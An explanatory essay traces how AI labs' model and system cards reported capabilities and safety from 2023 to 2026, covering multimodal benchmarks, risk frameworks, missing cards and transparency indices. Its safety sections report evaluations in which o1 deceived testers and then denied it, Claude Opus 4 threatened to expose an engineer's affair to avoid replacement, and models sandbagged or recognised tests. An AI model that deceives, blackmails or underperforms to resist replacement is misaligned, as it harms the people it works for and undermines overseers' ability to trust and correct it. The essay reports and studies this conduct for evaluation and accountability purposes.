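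Google's models also processed video as a series of still images. Google took 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip, which in a ten-minute video would be about 40 seconds apart. On the Perception Test, a set of multiple-choice questions about short videos, Gemini Ultra got 54.7% right, against 46.3% for the best earlier system. Several of the benchmarks consist of YouTube links, and Google could use only the videos that were still online in November 2023. These benchmarks shrink as videos are taken down, so a lab that repeats one a year later will be using a slightly different set of videos.

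The report has five rows on sound, covering speech transcription and translation. The main measure is the word error rate, which is roughly the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. On FLEURS, a test in 62 languages, the mid-sized Gemini Pro had an error rate of 7.6%, compared with 17.6% for OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper. Google disclosed that it had trained Gemini on FLEURS's practice recordings. Without them, Gemini Pro's error rate was 15.8%, which is still lower than Whisper's but by a much smaller margin.

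Google states in the audio section that it had not evaluated Gemini Ultra on audio, and the scores there are for Pro and a small model called Nano-1. Yet in the introduction, Google credits Ultra with records on 30 of 32 benchmarks, including all five for speech. Those five records therefore belong to other models. Google expected Ultra to score even higher because it is larger, which is a reasonable guess, but it had not tested this.

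### Talking with GPT-4o

People could talk to ChatGPT before any of the GPT models behind it had a score for speech. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), which announced the first of these models to have one, explains how the older voice mode worked. One model transcribed what the user said, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third model read it out. With GPT-4, this took 5.4 seconds on average. GPT-4 received no sound, so it couldn't detect a speaker's tone or tell two voices apart, and its text scores adequately described its role in the process.

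GPT-4o takes in and produces sound directly, responding in about a third of a second on average. At the launch on 13 May 2024, OpenAI published speech recognition and speech translation results that The Decoder, a technology news site, described as far better than those of GPT-4 and other models. Users could at first send the model only text and images and receive only text, with voice to follow over the next weeks and months.

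By August, OpenAI was running a limited trial of the new voice mode and needed to know whether the model answered as well aloud as in writing. It had no spoken questions for most of what it wanted to measure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), software read existing text questions aloud, GPT-4o replied in speech, and OpenAI scored the wording of the reply. This let OpenAI reuse many older tests, including questions from MMLU.

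OpenAI listed several gaps in the method. Equations and computer code are hard to follow when read aloud, so it left out subjects that depend on them. A wrong answer might result from an error in the software that read the question aloud. The synthetic speech also lacked background sounds such as traffic or a second person talking. Only the words of a reply were scored, so a reply in a strange voice could get full marks. OpenAI therefore built a separate check for whether the model kept to its assigned voice.

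Model cards were designed in 2018 partly to compare a model's performance for different groups of users. This became straightforward again once people could speak to GPT-4o, much as it had been for models that analyzed faces, because speech carries an accent and text does not. OpenAI gave the model the same questions in 27 English-speaking voices from a wide range of countries and in three of its own standard voices. Accuracy on four tests was slightly lower for the more varied voices, but the difference was not significant.

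### Operating a computer

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could use a desktop computer. The model receives screenshots and replies with instructions to move the pointer, click or type, and other software carries them out. Strictly speaking, this is a new skill rather than a new modality, because the model still takes images as input and produces text.

The test was OSWorld, which academic researchers had published in April 2024. Anthropic's recent cards include its successor, OSWorld 2.0. OSWorld has 369 tasks in ordinary programs, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, and a script checks the state of the machine afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of the tasks from screenshots alone, and 22.0% when it could take more steps. The next-best system completed 7.8%, and people completed about 72%.

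Anthropic advertised the product even though it failed most of its test, presumably because other companies' products failed more of it. The feature's first scores are also easy to misdate because Anthropic didn't write a new card for the upgrade. It published them in an addendum to the Claude 3 card from March, which is nominally seven months older than the feature.

### Did the product or the score come first?

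The dates only partly support the idea that labs report on a modality once they have a product that uses it and a public benchmark to test it with.

| Ability | Early public benchmark | First scores for a frontier model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image input | VQAv2, 2017 | GPT-4 launch post, March 2023 | ChatGPT, September 2023 |
| Video input | TVQA, 2018 | GPT-4 launch post, March 2023 | Gemini, December 2023 at the earliest |
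| Speech input | CoVoST 2, 2020 | Gemini report, December 2023 | Gemini 1.5 Pro for developers, April 2024 |
| Spoken conversation | OpenAI adapted text tests | GPT-4o system card, August 2024 | Limited trial in ChatGPT, by August 2024 |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld, April 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet documents, October 2024 | Public test version, same day |

The availability of a benchmark does seem to affect when labs report an ability. For four of the five abilities, a public test existed before any lab published a score. Researchers in computer vision and speech recognition had built the tests for images, video and speech years earlier for their own specialised systems, and the makers of general-purpose models could reuse them. The exception is spoken conversation, for which OpenAI made a test out of old material. This suggests that the lack of a benchmark delays reporting less when a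 lab has a product to release.

The half of the rule about products fits the evidence less well. OpenAI published image scores for GPT-4 six months before the public could send it pictures, and scores for video and speech input also appeared before a product did. Only computer use fits the rule well. ChatGPT's first voice mode is the opposite kind of counterexample. The product and many speech benchmarks existed, but GPT-4 had no speech scores because a separate model transcribed what users said.

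These cases better fit the explanation that labs publish scores when they announce that the model itself can handle something new, whether or not anyone can use it yet. This doesn't explain GPT-4's video rows, because OpenAI hadn't announced that the model could handle video. A less flattering explanation is that labs publish scores when their models beat others. Google claimed a record on all 20 of its image, video and speech benchmarks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nearly twice as high as its closest rival on OSWorld. Five abilities and three companies are too few to separate the two explanations by date, and both probably play a part.

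When Google announced in December 2023 that Gemini could produce images, tests for image generators already existed, but the Gemini report gives no scores for image output. It has only a few examples, including a design for a green yarn avocado with a pink seed, and the model card at the back lists text as Ultra's only output. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o also has sample images, of a robot at a typewriter, but no scores for them. ChatGPT users could not make images with GPT-4o itself until 2025, so in this case the feature without scores was also unreleased.

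## 2023 to 2025: tests of dangerous abilities and of model behaviour

In late 2023 the leading labs began to list dangerous abilities that they hoped their models lacked, such as knowledge of nerve agents. Test results for these abilities don't attract customers the way a high score in mathematics can. Labs report them largely because their own policies commit them to running such tests before release.

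OpenAI had already asked outside experts to test GPT-4 for dangers of this kind before its launch in March 2023. The company did not yet have a fixed list of abilities to check in every new model, and it had not said what result would delay a release.

### Three risk policies and their thresholds

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, according to the entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and requires Anthropic to apply a stricter level once a model passes a capability threshold. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the announcement of the October 2024 revision, names two thresholds, which are meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and the ability to independently carry out complex AI research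 that normally takes human expertise. In 2025 Anthropic added a CBRN threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes, and split the research threshold into one for automating entry-level work and one for dramatically speeding up progress.

OpenAI followed that December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which sets risk levels from low to critical in four categories (cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy). In cybersecurity, for example, a model is "medium" if it makes skilled attackers more than twice as fast at key tasks, and "high" if it can find and demonstrate valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI called the levels speculative, and said it would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place.

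OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as revised in April 2025, keeps only two capability levels, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI can now release a model with a High capability, but only if it judges the safeguards adequate. A model with a Critical capability needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before release.

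Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out in May 2024 and calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. By mid-2025 the three lists looked much alike:

| Policy | First version | Abilities tracked in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | CBRN weapons; AI research. Cyberattacks under study, with no formal threshold |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
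| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; AI research; deceptive alignment, meaning a model that deliberately undermines human control |

These thresholds describe what a model could do or help a person do, rather than test scores, so someone has to decide what score on which test would show that a model had crossed one. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests, but the final decision is a judgement based on all the evidence. Most later arguments about these chapters concern how to get from test scores to a judgement.

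### From a tracked category to a chapter

Each category that OpenAI's framework tracks leads fairly directly to a chapter in the model card. Staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which recommends what to do. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of testing, the evaluations for each tracked category and the reasoning behind its decision, with redactions where necessary. A card therefore has to cover biology even if the new model is no better at it than the last one.

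The biology chapter covers tests of whether a model could help at each stage of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release. Many of the tests are questions about problems in laboratory work. The chapter has grown a good deal, and in the GPT-6.2 system card it runs from page 7 to page 22 (Turner 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). In Bio-Probe, one of the newer tests, the model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics.

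For cybersecurity, labs mostly use capture-the-flag challenges and simulated networks called ranges. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a purpose-built system to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic reported cybersecurity tests for Claude Opus 4 even though its policy had no formal cyber threshold.

Model cards rely heavily on ordinary software tests in their sections on automated AI research. OpenAI's o1 system card of December 2024 reported whether the model could reproduce code changes made by OpenAI engineers. It also reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark on which labs often advertise their scores. OpenAI's GPT-5 card later cited METR's "time horizon", an estimate of how long a task a model can complete, as evidence on autonomy.

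The value of a standing chapter is that readers can follow one question from model to model:

| OpenAI release | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, as a precaution | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | High | Critical | High |

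OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has these findings on its first page. Labs keep replacing benchmarks, so few benchmark tables allow a comparison over nineteen months. The tests behind the ratings have also changed, but the thresholds have stayed much the same since April 2025.

### What happened to persuasion

In 2023, persuasion was a full risk category for OpenAI. It defined medium risk as matching typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, and critical risk as the power to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. In one test reported in the o1 card, the model wrote arguments on topics from a Reddit debating forum, and raters compared them with replies by the forum's users. OpenAI placed o1 at around the 80th to 90th percentile of those users and rated its persuasion risk medium, the highest level at which it then allowed a release.

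Four months later OpenAI removed the persuasion category. Under the revised framework, a tracked capability has to carry a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It said it would address persuasion through its ban on political campaigning with its products, its rules for model behaviour, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal in particular, while others commended OpenAI for clearer risk categories.

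OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion follows from its new criteria, though the timing looks awkward because persuasion was one of only two categories in which o1 had reached medium. A model that slowly shifts opinion before an election could do great damage without causing severe harm as OpenAI defines it. That definition may be too narrow. In September 2025, Google DeepMind instead added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation.

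OpenAI's cards still cover a related concern by testing the model's behaviour. The GPT-5.2 card of December 2025 includes a test on emotional reliance, which checks whether replies break OpenAI's policy. GPT-5.2 Thinking passed 95.5% of the time, up from 78.5% for its predecessor. The result is useful, but it doesn't measure how persuasive the model would be if someone asked it to persuade.

### Behaviour, awareness of tests, and welfare

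Tests of behaviour came into the cards mainly through outside testers and the labs' own alignment researchers. For the o1 card, OpenAI gave early access to Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems. Apollo put the model in invented situations where its instructions conflicted with what its developers or users wanted, to see whether it would deceive them. o1 sometimes did, and usually denied it when Apollo questioned it afterwards. Apollo concluded that the model was capable of simple scheming, but thought it too weak as an agent for this to lead to catastrophe. The tests show that o1 can deceive people under strong prompting, but give little idea of how often it does so in ordinary use.

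Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 system card of May 2025 includes a long alignment assessment. It covers hidden goals, deception, self-preservation, sabotage, flattery, and deliberate underperformance on tests (sandbagging). In the best-known scenario, Opus 4 works as an assistant at a fictional company and learns from emails that an engineer will soon replace it with another model and that the engineer is having an affair. Even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values, Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options.

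The chapter also covers whether the model can tell that it is being tested. If it can, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it acts elsewhere. Sandbagging similarly weakens dangerous-capability results, because a low score could mean that the model did not try. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research topic and suggests using a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability where it occurs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, quotes OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. He infers from the trend that future versions will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course, which goes further than OpenAI's own statement.

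These chapters are now among the longest. In the table of contents of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, alignment begins on page 20, monitorability (how well people can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions) on page 43, and dangerous capabilities on page 71. Hallucinations get about a page, although ordinary users encounter them far more often.

The Opus 4 card also has a chapter on the model's own welfare. Anthropic treated whether Claude has experiences or moral status as open questions. Researchers tested the model's preferences by offering it pairs of tasks, and reviewed its conversations for apparent distress. Opus 4 tended to avoid harmful tasks, and to end abusive conversations when it could. Eleos AI Research, a group that studies AI welfare, also interviewed the model and cautioned against taking its statements about itself at face value, since training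 and prompting shape them. A few months later Anthropic let Opus 4 end persistently abusive chats in its consumer app. None of the first ten chapters of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is about welfare.

### How safety results and benchmark scores came apart

OpenAI published GPT-4's exam scores and its discussion of safety in one file, with the system card at the back of the technical report. By the time of o1, it was publishing them separately. The September 2024 launch post gave the results in mathematics, programming and science, and the system card covered safety.

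Later documents keep to this division. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, the page that introduces the GPT-5.2 card, refers readers to the company's blog for an explanation of the model. The card's "Production Benchmarks" table scores the model on avoiding disallowed output in categories such as harassment and self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has headings mostly about professional work, coding and computer use, with short sections on cybersecurity and safety near the end.

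Anthropic moved ordinary benchmarks out of its model cards and later put them back. Its Claude 3 card of March 2024 had both benchmark tables and safety tests. The Claude Opus 4 card had no chapter of ordinary benchmarks, which Anthropic published in the launch post instead. Anthropic had restored them by the Claude Opus 4.5 card of November 2025 and has kept them in the card since. Google does roughly the reverse of OpenAI. Its short model cards for Gemini have a benchmark table and only a summary of the dangerous-capability results. Since Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it has published the details of those results in a separate Frontier Safety Framework report.

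The risk policies probably explain much of this. They specify what the safety results must cover and which internal committee receives them, and these arrangements are of little use to marketing staff. But the split makes comparison harder when a test is relevant to both safety and marketing, as coding tests are.

### Do the results support the conclusions?

By mid-2025 all three companies were publishing dangerous-capability results and concluding that their models were safe enough to release. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the labs' safety practices, argued in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that these conclusions generally did not follow from the results. He mainly objected that the companies rarely explain why their models' results indicate safety when they often look strong, or what result would have changed their conclusions.

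The card for OpenAI's o3 reports four biology tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation. On the other three, it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It still placed o3 below the High threshold and, as AI Lab Watch points out, did not explain why.

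OpenAI's conclusion has a reasonable defence. A novice with a good troubleshooting guide still has to obtain materials and work with their hands, so a model could beat experts on written questions without making a weapon much easier to build. But if that was OpenAI's reasoning, these four tests could not have shown that o3 was safe, however it scored, and the card should have included the evidence that did show it.

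Another weakness in the test results came out later. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory protocols, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better. OpenAI had asked for one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that o3 scored 44% on that version and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 card, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but nothing in the card indicated that a ceiling on scores might be hiding an improvement.

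Three months after o3, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model from the same family, as High in biology and chemistry. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. The decision suggests that Stein-Perlman was right that o3's results left little margin below the threshold, though it doesn't prove that o3 itself met it.

He also argued that labs underestimate their models' abilities because they test them badly. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 from the next. METR had got 0.51 from the older one. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but the gap between the two testers' scores for the older model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Stein-Perlman said he had cherry-picked such examples, since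 the labs publish too little for a systematic check. Labs have a commercial reason to get the highest score they can on an ordinary benchmark, but not on a test meant to show that a model is safe.

### STREAM and what has changed since

Two months later a group of researchers proposed a remedy for the reporting, though not for the tests themselves. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for describing a chemical or biological benchmark in a card, after consulting 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. A card should state, for example:

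- what danger the test is relevant to, and what score would count for or against it
- how many questions it has and how the lab graded them
- which version of the model took it, and with which safeguards switched on
- how human experts did
- what evidence would have led the lab to a different conclusion

If some details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the lab show them to an independent body, which then confirms in the card that it has seen them. The lab then has much less excuse for leaving out its reasoning altogether.

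Reed and colleagues, who all helped to write STREAM, then applied it to the cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published these before the standard existed, so this was a measure of ordinary practice. Of 23 criteria, at least one card satisfied 16 at least in part, but individual tests did much worse:

| Card | Best-described test: criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
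| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

No card gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers had prompted and equipped the model, or concrete conditions that would have changed the lab's conclusion. Stein-Perlman makes almost the same complaint about the missing conditions.

Some of the gaps would be cheap to fill. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see improvement but not what it meant. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts to Google's chart, and Gemini turned out to be ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the rest. (The comparison flatters Gemini on the virology test, where the humans took the harder version.)

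The labs do not seem to have announced that they follow STREAM, and it is hard to tell how much of the later improvement is due to it. The GPT-6.2 card shows which results OpenAI relied on by listing threshold tests separately from informational ones in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as well as biology. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' frameworks had become fuller but sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, and clarity about who makes the decisions.

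In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way as Astra approached that level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached it.

Outside testers now sometimes publish reports of their own. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates on which the group had access and lists which safeguards were on in each version it tested, both of which STREAM asks labs to report. The group had four days before its preliminary findings were due and about two and a half weeks in all. With OpenAI's separate biological filters off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an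 updated version that refused every one.

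## 2025 to 2026: missing and late cards, and the first legal requirements

At the start of 2025, neither American nor European law required developers to publish cards for their leading models. The large companies had promised governments to report on their models, and most usually did. But between March and July, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a prominent model without a card.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

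In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The sixth, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is to report publicly on capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. The companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope".

Those reports should cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The list leaves out ordinary skills such as mathematics or chart-reading, even though "capabilities" comes first in the commitment's heading, so a company could arguably keep the commitment without publishing any benchmark scores. The commitment also covers only models more powerful overall than anything already released, so a developer doesn't have to report on a model that comes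 close to the best.

Sixteen companies, this time including xAI, made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, commits them to "publicly report model or system capabilities", along with limitations and suitable uses. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing a model's risks. The promises cover any model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones.

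Neither text sets a deadline, a minimum length or a list of tests. Most of the arguments in 2025 were about what counts as a release and what counts as a frontier model.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in late March 2025, claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that Google told Fortune on 2 April that a card was "forthcoming", but that it had still not appeared a week later. According to Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage.

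Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, about three weeks after the model. It has seven numbered pages, although Fortune counted six. A table of 12 capability benchmarks, with scores for five competing models, fills one page. Google lists text, images, audio and video as inputs, but none of the benchmarks test audio or video.

Google reports much less about safety. It gives five results, each as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, it says that violations in one text test fell by 3.6 percentage points, but not how many remained. Google also lists dangerous-capability tests among its evaluations but gives no results for them, promising a separate report soon.

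Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the card "meager" and saw it as part of a race to the bottom. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) gives his two possible explanations. Either Google had not finished its safety tests, or it now withheld results until a model reached all users. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said a fuller report would follow once the model family was generally available. It had already told Fortune that it tested the model before release, which makes Bankston's second explanation more likely.

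Google's defence depends on a preview not counting as a release. That is hard to reconcile with the White House text, which refers to public releases and makes no exception for previews. Google was also offering the model to college students across the United States. A later version of the card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, relabels the March model "Experimental" and uses "Preview" for a newer version from May.

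A longer report appeared in late June, three months after the launch. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model and to name its outside testers. Google replied that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. Fortune had asked Google about this in April and got no answer.

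### GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson explaining that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. It released those two models later the same week, with a system card.

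OpenAI has a good case that it kept to the wording of its promises. Both texts cover only models at or beyond the frontier, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was behind it. But it also advertised GPT-4.1 as an improvement on GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks, though low enough to permit release. Kahn and Nolan object that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the more capable model's risks were still below the limit for release.

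Outsiders soon ran their own tests. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that sells tests of AI systems' weaknesses to attack, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI stood to gain from an alarming result, but OpenAI had not published a system card, so readers had no equivalent tests from OpenAI to compare it with.

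When OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it gave another reason for not publishing a card. *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* quotes the company as saying that the model "doesn't introduce new modalities or ways of interacting". This fits the pattern of 2023 and 2024, when labs tended to publish scores for images or speech when they announced that a model could handle them. By this reasoning, a model can also get much better at existing skills without needing a new card.

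### Grok 4

xAI presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 in an hour-long demonstration. In Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), Elon Musk describes the model as "Ph.D. level in everything". The day before, an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler in public posts, which nobody mentioned during the demonstration.

xAI published no card and did not answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quotes the company's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who said that xAI had run dangerous-capability tests. He gave no results. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI complained in Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* that there was no information about any safety test. Both work for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, but they were right that xAI had published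 nothing.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch, and has seven pages plus references. It is almost the reverse of Google's card. xAI mentions record scores on academic and industry benchmarks in the first sentence and then reports none of them. The tables cover refusals, dishonesty, political bias, persuasion, and knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks.

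The business version of Grok 4 scored 60% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test and the consumer version scored 71%, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI still rated the overall risk of misuse as low because it had added filters and instructions to refuse harmful requests. Grok 4 answered at most 1% of the harmful requests in xAI's own test set, even when the testers tried to trick it.

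AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* disputes that these safeguards worked. It reports that about a week after the card came out, Grok 4 complied with a plain request for instructions to make the nerve agent sarin, though it later stopped doing so. A fixed set of test requests can easily miss what a determined person would try, and xAI described no attempt by human testers to break the safeguards.

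xAI also changed the card without notice. According to AI Lab Watch, xAI at first named the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester. A day or two later it deleted the name and a paragraph about the institute's findings, including that Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon. xAI kept the card's date of 20 August and its statement that "third-party testing" had found the model's hacking skills below those of a professional.

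### Which results were missing

The first documents for the three models had different gaps:

| Model | Public release | First card | Ordinary capability results in the card | Dangerous-capability results in the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | 16 April 2025, 7 pages | 12 benchmarks | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025, 7 pages and references | None | Biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, persuasion |

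Critics of all three releases asked for safety results. None seems to have complained about missing math or programming scores, because the companies had advertised those at launch. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* notes that the word "safety" does not appear in Google's announcement of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The critics focused on safety, so the disputes offer little evidence about capability reporting. Public pressure can get a company to publish an overdue safety report, as Google and xAI both eventually did. Nobody put similar pressure on Google over the missing audio and video scores.

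xAI later gave capabilities much more room. In its card for Grok 4.5, xAI describes the primary purpose of the document as "to detail the capabilities" of the model.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure whether documentation is getting better or worse overall. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published it three times. They check 100 items, such as the wages a developer pays the workers who prepare its data, and give the developer a point for each one it discloses.

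| Edition | Developers | Where the information came from | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents that the researchers found | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the developers | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 developers; the researchers prepared the other 6 | 41 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) explains that the first two means are based on the same 100 indicators. The researchers changed the list for the third and newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Stanford HAI announced the results in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and the title gives the team's interpretation of them.

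The fall of 17 points probably exaggerates the decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. Six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, did not submit their own reports. Companies that submit reports can add facts that are not in their public documents, which probably helps explain the high mean in 2024. For the same reasons, the small rise from 2023 to 2025 is also hard to interpret.

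The original list's capability indicators cover whether the developer describes the model's capabilities, demonstrates them, publishes test results by the time of release, gives outsiders enough detail to repeat the tests, and has a third party evaluate the model. Separate indicators cover the input and output modalities. None of these specifies which abilities a developer should test, so Google could describe Gemini's skill with text and images, test it well, and earn the points without publishing a score for speech.

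*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) also scores documentation, and gives ordinary skills even less weight. It used three language models to grade the documentation of 50 models against a weighted checklist. Safety evaluations and critical risks account for 45% of the score, and inputs and outputs for 6%. The checklist has no item for ordinary benchmark results, although the paper elsewhere recommends an essential field for naming a model's main benchmarks. xAI scores about 80%, which puts it in the top group.

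Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names in 100 cards from Hugging Face and five from leading labs, including 97 for information about usage and 52 for evaluation. Finding the same fact in two cards can therefore take some work, and software that looks for a standard heading will often miss it.

### Page counts in 2026

In July 2026, an online discussion compared the labs by the length of their latest documents: 319 pages for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 77 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 26 for Google's Gemini 3. All three are far longer than the seven-page cards of 2025. But page count is a poor way to rank the labs' openness, because the documents serve different purposes.

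Anthropic's file includes ordinary benchmarks, while OpenAI publishes most of its own in launch posts. The Google figure most likely refers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which covers severe risks rather than ordinary skills.

The comparison also used an old Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, which dates from November 2025. By July 2026 Google had issued cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google releases many variants and gives most of them a card. In late November 2026 its list had 16 Gemini cards dated that year, several of them for models that specialise in sound or images. Adding up the pages for a whole model family would narrow the gap with Anthropic, though probably not close it.

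Gemini 4 Argon has a card, dated 13 October 2026. But on 23 November, Google's list of model cards had no entry for two newer models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon. Selected users had been able to try Carbon since October, and Google had released Neon five days earlier. The list may lag behind the releases, or the information may be on another page.

The cards have become fuller since the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promises more essential information than earlier cards, and mentions training data, distribution and intended uses. European regulators had begun asking for these items three months earlier, which may be part of the reason.

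### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The code includes a documentation form for every general-purpose model. The company gives the form to the EU's AI Office on request and some of its contents to businesses that build on the model, but doesn't have to publish any of it.

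The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most powerful models. It requires tests and a detailed report on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

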